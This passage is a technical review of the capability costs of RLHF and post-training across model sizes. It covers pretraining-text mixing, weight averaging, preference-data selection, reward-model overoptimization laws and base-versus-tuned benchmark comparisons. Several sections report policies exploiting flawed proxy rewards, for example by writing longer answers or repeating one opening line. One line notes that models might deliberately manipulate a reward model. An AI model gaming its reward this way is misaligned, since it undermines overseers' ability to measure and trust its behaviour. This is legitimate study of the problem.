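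Results on other tests were more mixed. The largest model's few-shot score rose from 61.4 to 71.1 on RTE, fell from 79.8 to 65.4 on WSC, and stayed at 94.4 on SST, a test of classifying film reviews as positive or negative. RTE has only 277 questions and WSC 104, so their scores are noisy. On SST without examples, RLHF raised the two smaller models' scores by more than 20 points and the largest model's by 2. But with examples, the smaller models scored about 5 points below their base models, so their zero-shot gain probably came from learning what kind of answer to give.

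The table does not establish a general rule about size, because it covers only three sizes and a large model has more points to lose. OpenAI also tried only two learning rates for the 175-billion-parameter policy because of the compute required, but searched a wider range for the smaller ones. A better learning rate might have reduced the largest model's losses.

OpenAI's supervised models, which were trained on the sample answers without reinforcement learning, show a different trend. On SQuAD they scored 12.2, 8.4 and 3.9 points below GPT-3, in order of increasing size. On QuAC the smallest matched its base model and the largest beat its own by 3.4 points. Larger models thus fared better after supervised training, at least on these two tests, and most of the damage at 175 billion parameters seems to have come from reinforcement learning. The comparison is inexact because the RLHF runs started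 from different supervised models, which were trained for two passes through the data instead of 16 and with some pretraining text mixed in.

### Mixing pretraining text into reinforcement learning

OpenAI's remedy was to keep training the policy on ordinary text during reinforcement learning. The training maximizes

objective = E[ r(x, y) − β log( π(y | x) / π_SFT(y | x) ) ] + γ E[ log π(z) ]

where E means an average. The first average is the usual reward minus a KL penalty, with x for a customer's prompt, y for the policy's answer and r for the reward model's score. π(y | x) and π_SFT(y | x) are the probabilities that the policy and the supervised starting model give to that answer. OpenAI set β, the weight of the penalty, to 0.02.

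The remedy adds the second average, in which z is a passage drawn at random from GPT-3's pretraining data and log π(z) is higher when the policy predicts that passage better. The weight γ sets how much this average counts in the objective. It was 27.8 in the final models, and setting it to zero gives RLHF without the remedy.

For each small batch, the training program computes a change to the parameters that makes high-reward answers more probable, then a second change that makes the model better at predicting a batch of pretraining passages. It multiplies the second change by γ, adds it to the first and updates the model with the sum. OpenAI used eight pretraining passages for every answer, which doubled the training time. Even so, training the largest InstructGPT this way took less than 2% of the computation used to pretrain GPT-3.

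The KL penalty compares the policy with an earlier model only on answers to the customers' prompts, so strengthening it does little to protect abilities that those prompts seldom use, such as translation. When Ouyang and colleagues tested a stronger penalty on the 1.3-billion-parameter model, raising β a hundredfold, to 2.0, never fully restored the SQuAD and DROP scores and greatly reduced the reward. Setting γ to 20 or more restored both scores.

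The next table shows the gain over GPT-3 in points, first for RLHF alone and then for RLHF with pretraining text.

| Test | 1.3 billion | 6 billion | 175 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD v2, few-shot | −10.8 → −0.5 | −10.0 → +1.5 | −17.8 → +0.2 |
| SQuAD v2, zero-shot | −6.6 → −6.5 | −11.2 → −11.4 | −20.6 → −4.5 |
| DROP, few-shot | −3.8 → −1.5 | −3.0 → −0.7 | −7.5 → −1.9 |
| DROP, zero-shot | −3.0 → −3.0 | −7.6 → −9.3 | −14.5 → −12.3 |
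| French to English, few-shot | −9.7 → −3.7 | −5.5 → −1.9 | −13.4 → −3.2 |
| French to English, zero-shot | −10.8 → −4.9 | −9.8 → −4.6 | −14.8 → −4.6 |

When the prompt included examples, the remedy recovered most of the loss at every model size, and the remaining loss did not grow steadily with size. All three models scored slightly better than GPT-3 on HellaSwag. OpenAI had chosen γ using SQuAD and DROP, so translation is a fairer test, and the remedy recovered less of the loss on it.

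The remedy worked less well without examples. It did not improve the two smaller models' scores on SQuAD, and the largest model remained 12.3 points below GPT-3 on DROP. That model was only 1.9 points behind with examples, so it can't have lost much of its ability to read a passage. The form of its answers is a more likely reason for the gap. The expected answers on DROP are a few words long, such as "25 to 44", and a model that replies in a full sentence scores lower for the same information.

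Labelers liked models trained with and without the pretraining text about equally, so the remedy did little to reduce the gain that OpenAI cared about most. Even with the remedy, the length of training still mattered. When the team trained the 1.3-billion-parameter model for twice as long, its SQuAD and DROP scores fell from above GPT-3's to slightly below.

### Why OpenAI found a tax and Anthropic a bonus

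Part of the disagreement probably comes from the choice of tests. OpenAI's biggest losses were in reading comprehension and translation, and the seven benchmarks on which Anthropic reported a bonus included neither. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* studied a 3-billion-parameter model whose reading and translation scores fell throughout preference training, while its scores on a group of question-answering tests that included ARC rose at first and then fell. A team that tested only question answering partway through such a run would have reported a bonus.

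The choice of tests can't fully explain the difference between the two companies' results, because both used HellaSwag. Anthropic's large models improved on it when given no examples in the prompt, whereas OpenAI's largest model fell from 78.1 to 74.3 before the remedy.

The training differed in several ways that could matter:

- OpenAI's policies started from models trained on people's sample answers, and Anthropic's from models trained to imitate the effect of a prompt. OpenAI's separate supervised model already scored only 75.3 on HellaSwag, so this stage may account for much of the loss there.
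- OpenAI's reward model had 6 billion parameters, about a thirtieth as many as the largest policy. Anthropic had a reward model as large as its largest policy, which may have been harder to exploit.
- OpenAI trained on customers' requests and allowed answers of up to 1,000 tokens, while Anthropic trained on conversations and capped replies at 128.

A weak KL penalty probably did not cause OpenAI's capability loss, since OpenAI's coefficient was 20 times Anthropic's, although the two reward scales may differ. Pretraining text cannot explain why Anthropic's larger models avoided the loss, since Anthropic mixed in none. The loss may also return somewhere above 52 billion parameters, the largest size Anthropic trained. Neither company trained a model between that size and 175 billion, and no experiment has changed these conditions one at a time.

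### Averaging the weights before and after RLHF

Mixing in pretraining text requires access to the pretraining data, which many developers don't have. The team behind *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* found a remedy that needs only two copies of the model, one from before RLHF and one from after. It combines each pair of corresponding parameters:

θ_average = (1 − α) × θ_before + α × θ_after

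Setting α to 0 gives the earlier model, and setting it to 1 gives the later one. The team can change α without retraining and recommends a value of 0.2.

The main experiments used OpenLLaMA-3B. The team first trained it on chatbot conversations, then used Anthropic's preference data in a simpler procedure than PPO. The model wrote 32 answers to each prompt, a reward model picked the best, and the team trained the model on those. Averaging gave a better balance between reward and benchmark scores than nearly all the alternatives, which included stopping early, penalizing changes to the parameters and training only a small set of added parameters. Averaging also did better than a stronger KL penalty in runs with PPO.

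Mixing in pretraining text protected reading comprehension better than averaging did, but averaging did better on question answering and translation. This resembles OpenAI's few-shot results, where pretraining text restored SQuAD almost completely but translation only partly. The team that tested averaging suggests that even a large sample of pretraining text covers a tiny fraction of the original 1.2 trillion tokens, so the sample may contain few examples of some abilities.

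Averaging only the first third of the network's layers improved both the reward and the benchmark scores. The team attributes this to early layers representing basic features of language that chat and benchmark tasks share, so that combining two versions of these layers provides more features for both kinds of task. The team therefore refined the method to give each third of the network its own α.

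The team tried this refinement on two existing models with 7 billion parameters. Compared with ordinary preference training, it raised Zephyr-7B-β's scores from 37.5 to 38.9 in reading comprehension, from 66.3 to 66.6 in question answering and from 36.6 to 37.2 in translation. The share of answers that GPT-4 preferred to its own reference answers also rose, from 8.1% to 9.3%. The changes on Zephyr-7B-Gemma were similar but mostly smaller. These gains are modest, and without published scores from before preference training, it is unclear how much of the lost performance averaging restored. The results also can't isolate the effect of size, because the 3-billion- and 7-billion-parameter models differed in pretraining and preference training too.

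### Changing the reward and the preference data

The remedies above leave the feedback unchanged and limit the damage it does. In *Rethinking the Role of Proxy Rewards in Language Model Alignment*, Kim and Seo (2024) instead changed the reward and kept the same starting model. They measured the alignment tax on Super-Natural Instructions, scoring answers by their overlap with reference answers, and used an automatic judge to determine win rates.

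| Reward used in PPO | Win rate | Super-Natural Instructions |
|---|---|---|
| None (supervised model) | 23.2 | 34.9 |
| UltraRM, a 13-billion-parameter reward model | 34.1 | 28.8 |
| StarlingRM, a 34-billion-parameter reward model | 44.0 | 17.3 |
| Length only | 24.1 | 7.4 |
| Length, little repetition and relevance | 41.5 | 22.6 |
| The same for open questions, a reference answer for closed ones | 37.2 | 34.9 |

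The drop in score ranged from nothing to 27.5 points, depending only on the reward. The reward in the last row avoided the drop by encouraging long answers only to open questions, such as how to make a good first impression. For questions with a definite answer, it favoured replies close to a reference answer. When Kim and Seo assigned questions to the two types at random, the score fell to 28.4. Much of the drop here seems to come from rewarding a model for elaborate answers where the test calls for short ones.

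Kim and Seo also trained Vicuna models with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on this last reward. Both improved their win rates by about 5 to 6 points. The study doesn't report Super-Natural Instructions scores for these two models, so it doesn't show whether any loss of capability differs between the two sizes.

Developers can also choose which preference data to use. Kim, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models*, used DPO to train two models that had already been through post-training, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Their method, BALIGN, gives each pair of answers a risk score and keeps the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores. A pair scores high in any of three cases:

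- The starting model already strongly favours one of the two answers. If it favours the preferred one, there is little left to learn, and if it favours the other, training has to make large changes to overturn that.
- The answers differ greatly in length, so that training responds to length more than to quality.
- The wording resembles that of the general tasks the developer wants to protect. In the experiments, such pairs mainly taught the model less about people's preferences.

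The first of these had the clearest effect on forgetting. The team divided the data into five equal parts by this score and trained a separate copy of the same Llama model on each. The average over five general benchmarks fell by 0.08 points with the safest fifth and by 3.48 with the riskiest.

The next table gives the loss on those benchmarks, followed by the gain in preference accuracy, which is the share of answer pairs in which the model assigns a higher probability to the preferred answer than to the rejected one.

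| Model and type of data | All data | Random 5% | BALIGN's 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, helpfulness | −5.35, +3.76 | −2.09, +3.16 | −0.86, +4.61 |
| Qwen 7B, helpfulness | −2.31, +3.33 | −1.13, +1.92 | −0.38, +3.39 |
| Llama 8B, harmlessness | −5.42, +8.67 | −1.08, +7.00 | −0.93, +10.82 |
| Qwen 7B, harmlessness | −1.49, +8.06 | −0.70, +3.46 | −0.13, +8.37 |

Training on a random 5% of the data removed more than half of the loss in all four cases. Much of BALIGN's advantage over full training therefore comes from training less. Careful selection mattered more for the preference gain, which was smaller with a random sample, and much smaller for Qwen. However, preference accuracy is a limited measure because it doesn't test whether people like the answers the model writes.

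Kim and colleagues compared two models of nearly the same size, not different sizes within one family. On the full helpfulness data, Llama lost more than twice as much as Qwen. Most of that difference came from grade-school mathematics, where Llama fell from 84.9 to 76.3 and Qwen from 84.1 to 83.9, and from following precise instructions, where Llama lost 9.9 points and Qwen 6.0.

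## Two tests with a fixed reward model: larger models gained less

The benchmark changes that OpenAI and Anthropic reported were side effects of training for a high reward. Two other studies measured how much policies of different sizes improved at what the reward model was meant to reward. Both kept the reward model fixed across policy sizes, and in both the larger policies gained less.

### A reward model in place of people

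Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, studied how far training against an imperfect reward model can go before the answers get worse, a problem known as overoptimization. Measuring this with people would have taken too many judgments, so they treated the scores from the InstructGPT project's 6-billion-parameter reward model, the "gold" rewards, as the truth.

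The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, marking the one it scored higher in each pair as preferred. Gao and colleagues trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these pairs. They then optimized policies against a proxy and recorded both the proxy and gold rewards. The policies were GPT-3 models that had already had supervised training on people's sample answers. Some runs used PPO with no KL penalty, and others used best-of-n sampling, which selects the answer the proxy scores highest from n generated by the policy and leaves the policy's parameters unchanged.

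The paper illustrates the problem with the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Out of 10 answers, a proxy with 12 million parameters scored "A sponge" highest. Out of 100, it scored a remark about tornadoes highest. The top proxy score rose from 0.23 to 0.90, but the gold score of the selected answer fell from 0.48 to −0.34. A larger set of answers is more likely to include one that the proxy overrates. Results for a single question are erratic, but the average gold reward over many questions rises at first and later falls as the number of answers grows.

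### The fitted law

For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues fitted this curve to the gold reward:

R(d) = d(a − b log d)

Here d is the square root of the KL distance, and log is the natural logarithm. R is the gold reward gained since the start of training, measured in standard deviations. The constant a controls the initial rise, and b controls how strongly the curve bends downwards.

The reward peaks where the slope of the curve is zero:

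a − b log d − b = 0

This gives log d = a/b − 1, so the peak is at

d* = exp(a/b − 1)

At that point a − b log d* equals b, so the highest gain is R(d*) = b × d*.

With the invented values a = 1 and b = 0.4, the reward peaks at d* = exp(1.5), about 4.5, which corresponds to a KL distance of about 20. The gain there is about 1.8. Further training lowers the reward, which returns to its starting value at d = exp(2.5), about 12.2, and then falls below it.

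The law is an empirical fit to measured curves. It fails very close to the start, where it implies an infinitely steep rise. The evidence for the best-of-n version, R(d) = d(a − b × d), is stronger in one respect, because the team chose that form using data for up to 1,000 answers per question and it then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000.

With the policy fixed at 1.2 billion parameters, larger proxy reward models had a lower b and about the same a. In the invented example, lowering b from 0.4 to 0.3 moves the peak from 4.5 to 10.3 and raises the gain from 1.8 to 3.1. A better reward model therefore lets training go further before the gain peaks, and the peak gain is larger.

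### The larger policy started higher and gained less

Gao and colleagues tested the effect of policy size by optimizing policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters against the same 12-million-parameter proxy. The larger policy started with a higher gold reward, and its reward rose less before peaking. The difference was clearest with best-of-n sampling. A proxy with 3 billion parameters gave similar results.

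Both policies peaked at almost the same KL distance, and the gap between the proxy and gold rewards was about the same for both, though one might expect a larger policy to find the proxy's flaws sooner. In the fitted law, the position of the peak depends only on the ratio a/b, so a policy that peaks at the same distance with half the gain must have half the a and half the b. With a = 0.5 and b = 0.2, for example, the peak is still at 4.5 but the gain is only 0.9.

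Because R starts at zero for every policy, it does not show which policy is better. Suppose the small policy starts at a gold reward of 0 and gains 1.8, while the large one starts at 1.2 and gains 0.9. The large policy finishes ahead, at 2.1 compared with 1.8. Gao and colleagues did find that larger policies performed better overall. R also leaves out what each policy had already gained from supervised training.

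This is limited evidence for a general rule. The team tested only two policy sizes, mostly with default PPO settings. The gold model was also no larger than the larger policy, and it may have missed improvements in that policy's answers that people would have noticed.

### From 9 billion to 200 billion parameters

Hou and colleagues tested a wider range of policy sizes, with 9 billion, about 32 billion and about 200 billion parameters. They trained their reward models on preferences between chat answers and on labels marking solutions to mathematics and programming problems as right or wrong. They measured accuracy on real tests, so their results do not depend on a gold model's scores.

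With a 32-billion-parameter reward model, the average gain on three reasoning tests fell steadily as the policy grew, from 4.4 points at 9 billion parameters to 1.9 at 200 billion. The tests were MATH (competition mathematics), GPQA (graduate-level science) and LiveCodeBench (programming). The gain also shrank as the policy grew with a 200-billion-parameter reward model, so the decline can't be explained entirely by the reward model being smaller than the policy.

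Hou and colleagues tested chat only with the 9-billion-parameter policy, so the size comparison does not include it. The smaller of two reward models did better on chat, and the researchers suspected that the larger one had fitted noise in people's preferences. The larger reward model did better on reasoning, as the table of scores for the 9-billion-parameter policy shows.

| Test | Before RLHF | 9-billion reward model | 32-billion reward model |
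|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 48.2 | 51.4 | 53.5 |
| GPQA | 27.8 | 30.1 | 32.6 |
| LiveCodeBench | 21.0 | 24.0 | 24.3 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 85.3 | 85.0 | 86.5 |
| MMLU | 71.4 | 71.0 | 70.4 |

The largest policy gained fewer points, but it may have corrected at least as large a share of its errors. The 9-billion-parameter policy started with an average of about 32% on the three reasoning tests, so its gain of 4.4 points removed about 6.5% of its errors. The largest policy's gain of 1.9 points would have removed the same share if it had started at about 71%. Hou and colleagues do not give its starting score, so it is unclear whether it corrected a smaller share.

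### Why a good policy may have less to gain

Gao and colleagues found the smaller gain unsurprising, since a policy that already answers well has less to learn from the same reward model. Reinforcement learning compares a policy's answers with one another. If all of its answers to a question are about equally good, they get similar scores, and training has little to reinforce.

An experiment in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) supports this. A perfectly accurate reward model whose scores varied little across the policy's answers raised the true reward much more slowly than less accurate models did. But this result is about the speed of learning, while the larger policy in Gao's experiment had a lower peak gain.

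A theoretical result may help to explain the lower peak. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived an upper limit on the gain:

gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

K is the KL distance that training allows, M is the number of comparisons behind the reward model, p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt, and σ is the spread of true quality among the answers. The "min" means the smaller of the two quantities sets the limit, so a larger K stops helping once it exceeds the limit set by the comparisons.

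Suppose the term with M equals 8. The gain can't exceed 4 with σ = 1 or 2 with σ = 0.5, but in both cases the limit stops rising at K = 8. So if a larger policy's answers vary less in quality, the formula allows it a smaller gain, but further training stops helping at the same point. That matches what Gao and colleagues saw. It is only a possible explanation, because Aouad and colleagues assumed that quality is normally distributed and tested a single policy, with 4 billion parameters. They varied M from 600 to 300,000, and their results supported the predicted effect of more comparisons.

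Hou and colleagues instead suspected errors in the reward model, which add noise to training. Their procedure could make this worse for a strong policy. For each prompt, they took each sampled answer's reward, subtracted the average and divided by the standard deviation. This puts two answers that scored 0.90 and 0.92 as far apart as two that scored 0.2 and 0.8. When every answer is good, much of the difference between their rewards may be error, which the rescaling magnifies. The team did not test this, but found that rewards kept rising during training after most test scores had levelled off.

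### How this fits with Anthropic's results

These results are compatible with Anthropic's because Gao and Hou measured progress on the training goal itself, while Anthropic's losses in small models and gains in large ones were on benchmarks unrelated to the training. A small model can improve more than a large one at the training goal and still lose other abilities, as Anthropic's small models did, while the large one keeps them.

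With the larger reward model, the 9-billion-parameter policy in Hou's study improved its reasoning scores by 3 to 5 points, but its MMLU score fell by one. When the team sampled 16 answers per prompt instead of four, the MMLU loss grew to two points.

Anthropic's training curves are a closer comparison, because they also show progress on the trained goal. Anthropic trained policies of different sizes against the same 52-billion-parameter reward model, and as d increased, their rewards rose at roughly the same rate. So a larger policy does not always gain less, even on the trained goal. Anthropic's reward model was at least as large as every policy, and its policies had no supervised training on people's sample answers, which may have left the large ones more to learn. The curves show the reward model's own scores, not an independent measure of quality.

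### DPO: small models got worse sooner

DPO has no separate reward model to hold fixed, but it can also overoptimize. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, which use different loss functions. They trained Pythia models with 1 billion, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using seven strengths of the KL penalty. GPT-4 compared each model's summaries with those in the dataset.

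As the policies moved further from their starting models, their win rates rose and then fell. Runs with weak penalties often did best after a quarter of the training data. Gao's law fitted the win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL distance. A quadratic curve in d fitted about equally well, so the results don't favor Gao's law over that curve.

Unlike in Gao's experiment, model size clearly affected overoptimization. Under the same penalties, the 1-billion-parameter model moved much further from its starting point, performed poorly and began to decline almost immediately. The 6.9-billion-parameter model was less prone to overoptimization, and with IPO it showed little or no decline.

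The two findings are compatible because DPO makes the policy act as its own reward model, with a reward implied by its probabilities. A smaller policy is therefore also a smaller reward model. Gao and colleagues found that smaller reward models are easier to overoptimize, so the smallest Pythia model may have declined early because its implied reward was a poor measure of summary quality.

A test of answer length by Rafailov and colleagues supports this reading. Length alone predicted the implicit reward much better in the 1-billion-parameter model than in the two larger ones. Length is an easy feature to learn, but a model that relies on it will make mistakes once longer summaries stop being better.

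Neither study tested policies near the size of today's leading models. Canale compares the two results with earlier work on reinforcement learning, in which more capable agents often exploited flawed rewards and got a higher proxy reward but a lower true reward than weaker agents. Gao and colleagues warned that their law might fail for models able to manipulate a reward model deliberately.

### Larger reward models for larger policies

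If a fixed reward model holds back large policies, developers could enlarge it along with the policy. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, varied both sizes, but not together. They used an online form of DPO to train Qwen3 models to write short stories. In this method, a reward model compares pairs of new stories from the policy. A 32-billion-parameter model trained on Reddit votes provided the gold judgments. The researchers converted these into Elo ratings, which rank models by their wins and losses against one another.

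Some of the reward models output a verdict directly. The table shows the ratings of policies trained with them, averaged over each run's five best checkpoints.

| Policy | Reward model | Gold rating |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 4 billion | 1467 |
| 4 billion | 8 billion | 1513 |
| 4 billion | 14 billion | 1630 |
| 8 billion | 4 billion | 1645 |

Enlarging the reward model helped even when it was already bigger than the policy. Doubling the policy's size helped about as much as making the reward model three and a half times larger. These comparisons use final ratings, not each policy's improvement over its starting point, so they don't show whether the larger policy improved less.

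The larger policies peaked earlier when trained with other reward models, which wrote out their reasoning before giving a verdict. The 8-billion-parameter policy peaked at about step 130 and the 4-billion one at about step 320, while the two smallest were still near their best when the runs ended at about step 460. Gao and colleagues found no such difference, but they measured KL distance rather than steps. Raychev and colleagues suggest that larger policies may exploit a reward model's weaknesses sooner, but did not establish the cause.

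The gold ratings may also overstate quality. In the run that used direct verdicts and 4 billion parameters in both models, 94% of the stories from the best checkpoint shared the same opening line. When a different Qwen3 model compared stories from the two kinds of training, it chose the story from direct-verdict training in only 42 of 80 cases.

Evidence from another task also favours larger reward models. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) compares reward models of 7 billion to 72 billion parameters, each used to train the same 7-billion-parameter policy. The largest gave the best results on the chat benchmark ArenaHard after a correction for style, and about 3% higher accuracy on AIME25, a mathematics test. With the smallest reward model, the policy tended to raise its reward by writing longer answers.

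The reward model can instead improve during training. In *SPARK* (2025), one model both answers questions and judges answers. The method trains the model by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers and reuses its attempts to train it to judge. The judge is therefore the same size as the policy and improves along with it. This could help a large policy if an outdated reward model limits its gain, but not if its answers already leave little to improve.

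## Base and tuned versions of current models compared

Comparisons between released base and tuned models cover all of post-training, unlike the experiments with a fixed reward model, which isolate one stage. Many current model families come in several sizes, so these comparisons can also show whether the gain still depends on size.

Munjal and colleagues compared eight such pairs, with 0.6 billion to 1 trillion parameters. They scored the models by pass@20, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of 20 attempts is correct. The table shows scores before and after tuning on two tests. Math-500 has 500 advanced mathematics problems, and the team graded the answers with two programs. MedCalc has about 1,000 clinical calculations, such as working out a risk score or a dose.

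| Model | Math-500, standard grader | Math-500, Math Verify | MedCalc, no examples | MedCalc, one example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 75.0 → 78.0 | 73.8 → 79.0 | 42.7 → 30.4 | 52.1 → 57.0 |
| SmolLM3 3B | 72.0 → 86.2 | 70.2 → 81.8 | 61.9 → 39.3 | 44.8 → 43.7 |
| Llama 3 3B | 29.0 → 67.2 | 33.6 → 64.2 | 62.1 → 28.9 | 46.4 → 34.6 |
| Qwen3 8B | 85.8 → 73.4 | 83.0 → 83.0 | 52.1 → 56.8 | 72.4 → 67.8 |
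| Qwen3 14B | 88.8 → 78.0 | 85.2 → 84.4 | 70.1 → 60.2 | 79.1 → 76.2 |
| Llama 3 70B | 52.6 → 59.8 | 53.2 → 56.8 | 51.7 → 44.9 | 61.6 → 42.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 (671B) | 89.8 → 95.2 | 86.0 → 89.4 | 63.0 → 65.8 | 79.0 → 74.8 |
| Kimi K2 (1T) | 93.8 → 94.2 | 89.0 → 88.6 | 76.2 → 70.1 | 89.4 → 74.8 |

With the standard grader, the two 3-billion-parameter models gained 14 and 38 points on Math-500, while Kimi K2, the largest model, gained 0.4. On MedCalc without examples, the same two models lost 23 and 33 points, more than any other model. Tuning thus appears to help small models more than larger ones at mathematics, but also to harm them more at medical calculation.

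The trend in mathematics depends partly on which base models were weak. Qwen3 0.6B gained only 3 to 5 points because its base version already solved about 75% of the problems. The base version of Llama 3 3B, which is five times the size, solved 29%, which left far more room for improvement.

Within each family, the gain from tuning shrinks more consistently as size increases. With Math Verify, it fell from 5.2 points to zero to −0.8 across the three Qwen models, from smallest to largest, and from 30.6 points for the 3-billion-parameter Llama to 3.6 for the 70-billion one. Tuning removed 46% of the smaller Llama's errors and 8% of the larger one's, so the larger model didn't gain less only because it had fewer errors to correct. However, the tuned smaller Llama also outscored the tuned larger one, which suggests that the two differ in more than size.

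The choice of grader matters most for models in the middle of the size range. Qwen3 8B lost 12.4 points with the standard grader and nothing with Math Verify. Munjal and colleagues checked some answers by hand and found that both graders made mistakes. Math Verify rejected a correct answer of 1/4 because the model had used a different typesetting command for the fraction, and both graders rejected a correct "C" because the reference answer had the letter in brackets.

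### Doubts about the medical results

The largest MedCalc losses may result from a copying error. Munjal and colleagues divide the test into seven categories. The base versions of SmolLM3 3B and Llama 3 3B have identical scores in six and differ by less than a point in the seventh. Two models from different companies are very unlikely to match so closely. These two are also the only base models whose scores fell when the prompt included an example, by 17 and 16 points. At least one of these sets of scores probably belongs to another model.

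The apparent 5-point gain for the smallest model, Qwen3 0.6B, is also unreliable, for a similar reason. In every category, the scores for its base version with one example match those for Qwen3 8B without examples.

Without the doubtful rows, the MedCalc results show little sign of a size trend. With no examples in the prompt, the tuned version scored 12 points lower than the base version at 0.6 billion parameters, 5 points higher at 8 billion, and 6 points lower at 1 trillion. With one example, Llama 3 70B and Kimi K2 had the largest losses.

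Lucky guesses may also have raised the base models' scores. In the diagnosis category, the base version of Qwen3 0.6B scored 93%, compared with 68% for the tuned Kimi K2, a model more than a thousand times its size. Many of the diagnosis questions ask for a total on a clinical points scale, which is a small whole number, so a model that tries 20 different answers has a good chance of getting one right. The same small base model scored 5% on date calculations, where the answer is much harder to guess.

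### Different kinds of attempts

Munjal and colleagues generated the 20 attempts differently for base and tuned models. For a base model, they started each attempt with a different one of the most probable first tokens, then always chose the most probable next token. For a tuned model, they sampled 20 times at a temperature of 0.05.

The temperature T controls how much chance enters into sampling. The model gives each possible token i a score z_i, and its probability is proportional to

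exp(z_i / T)

If one token's logit is one point higher than another's, the odds in its favour are about 2.7 to 1 at a temperature of 1 and about 485 million to 1 at 0.05. The tuned models' 20 attempts must therefore have been very similar, and their pass@20 was probably close to their single-attempt accuracy.

This gives the base models a large advantage on hard problems. A model with a 10% chance of solving a problem will succeed at least once in 20 independent attempts 88% of the time, but 20 nearly identical attempts leave its chance close to 10%. A model that succeeds 90% of the time can gain at most 10 points from repeated attempts. The method would therefore tend to exaggerate losses in weaker models, which are often the small ones. The gains of small models on Math-500 are more credible because they appeared despite this bias.

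Base models' outputs tend to vary more, so pass@20 can favour them even with the same sampling. The tuned Gemma model, for example, lost coverage on WebShop. Munjal and colleagues left a comparison with identical sampling to future work.

The instructions differed too. Tuned models had to give their reasoning and a short answer in JSON, a structured format, while a separate small model extracted the answers from the base models' text. Bai and colleagues had warned in 2022 that rigid formats can understate what tuned models know, and the results on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, suggest this happened here. Without examples, the five tuned models with 8 billion parameters or more solved only 58% to 70% of the problems, while the tuned Qwen3 0.6B solved 85%. Kimi K2 solved 68% of the GSM8K problems but 94% of the much harder problems in Math-500.

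With eight worked examples, all five of the larger tuned models scored above 91% on GSM8K. Without examples, they scored about 30 points below their base versions. Since they evidently had the ability, this drop is weak evidence of how tuning affected their mathematics. If it were taken as a measure of ability, it would show that tuning harmed large models more than small ones.

### Gains calculated from developers' scores

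Developers usually test their models in more favourable conditions. *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) lists scores for the base models. *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a later family that also handles images, and lists scores for tuned Qwen3 models as a baseline. The table combines these scores for two sets of exam questions. MMLU-Redux is a corrected selection from MMLU, and MMLU-Pro is a harder version with more answer options. In thinking mode, a tuned model writes out its reasoning before it answers.

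| Parameters | MMLU-Redux: base | Tuned | Tuned, thinking | MMLU-Pro: base | Tuned | Tuned, thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 61.7 | 63.6 | 73.9 | 36.8 | 42.3 | 58.1 |
| 4 billion | 72.8 | 77.3 | 83.7 | 50.6 | 58.0 | 70.4 |
| 8 billion | 76.2 | 79.5 | 87.5 | 56.7 | 63.4 | 74.6 |

Tuning helped at every size. Without thinking, the gain on MMLU-Pro was 5.5, 7.4 and 6.7 points, from the smallest model to the largest. With thinking, it was 21.3, 19.8 and 17.9 points, so the smallest model gained the most. But as a share of the base model's errors, the order is reversed. Tuning with thinking removed 34% of the errors at 1.7 billion parameters and 41% at 8 billion. On MMLU-Redux, the share rose from 32% to 47%.

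The post-training method mattered more than model size. The gains at the three sizes differ by only 2 points, but a later tuned version of the 4-billion-parameter model scored 69.6 on MMLU-Pro without thinking, compared with 58.0 for the earlier one. If both started from the same base model, the new training raised the gain from 7.4 to 19.0 points.

Some small models now also learn from larger ones during post-training. The Qwen team calls this method strong-to-weak distillation and credits it for the quality of its small vision-language models. A small model trained this way can benefit from abilities its developers first had to produce in a larger one.

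These gains are approximate, because the base models had five worked examples in the prompt, while the developers tuned and tested the other versions for use as assistants. The gains can also change considerably when another laboratory runs the tests. In *Olmo 3* (2025), the base version of Qwen3 8B scored 51.6 on the MATH test, compared with 60.8 in Qwen's own report. On MMLU-Pro it scored 50.3 in a multiple-choice format, while Qwen's figure of 56.7 came from prompts that showed worked reasoning. Using 50.3 as the base score would nearly double the tuned model's MMLU-Pro gain without thinking, from 6.7 points to 13.1.

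Comparing base and tuned scores from different laboratories can mislead, as Google's Gemma 3 shows. For the base version of the 27-billion-parameter model, Qwen's team measured 52.9 on MMLU-Pro and 77.6 on MMMLU, a multilingual exam test. *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) gives 67.6 and 70.7 for the tuned version. Taken at face value, tuning raised the MMLU-Pro score by 14.7 points and lowered the MMMLU score by 6.9. The model may have lost multilingual knowledge, or the drop may be due to the different prompts. The laboratories do agree on some tests. Qwen's scores for three sizes of base Gemma 3 on MGSM, a multilingual mathematics test, are within two points of Google's figures in *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025).

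Comparing tuned scores across generations doesn't isolate the gain from tuning either. The tuned Gemma 4 model with 2.3 billion parameters scored 60.0 on MMLU-Pro in thinking mode, well above the base version of Gemma 3 27B, but the improvement comes from new pretraining as well as post-training.

Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested both versions of each model themselves, which avoided the problem of mixed sources. They took each answer from the probabilities of the option letters, so the models did not have to write out any reasoning. On MMLU, the tuned versions of OLMo-2 7B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B scored within a point of their base versions, and Llama 3.1 8B gained 3 points. On TruthfulQA, the four gained 6 to 17 points. None of them lost accuracy on either test, although they are about the size of the largest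 model that FLAN's tuning harmed.

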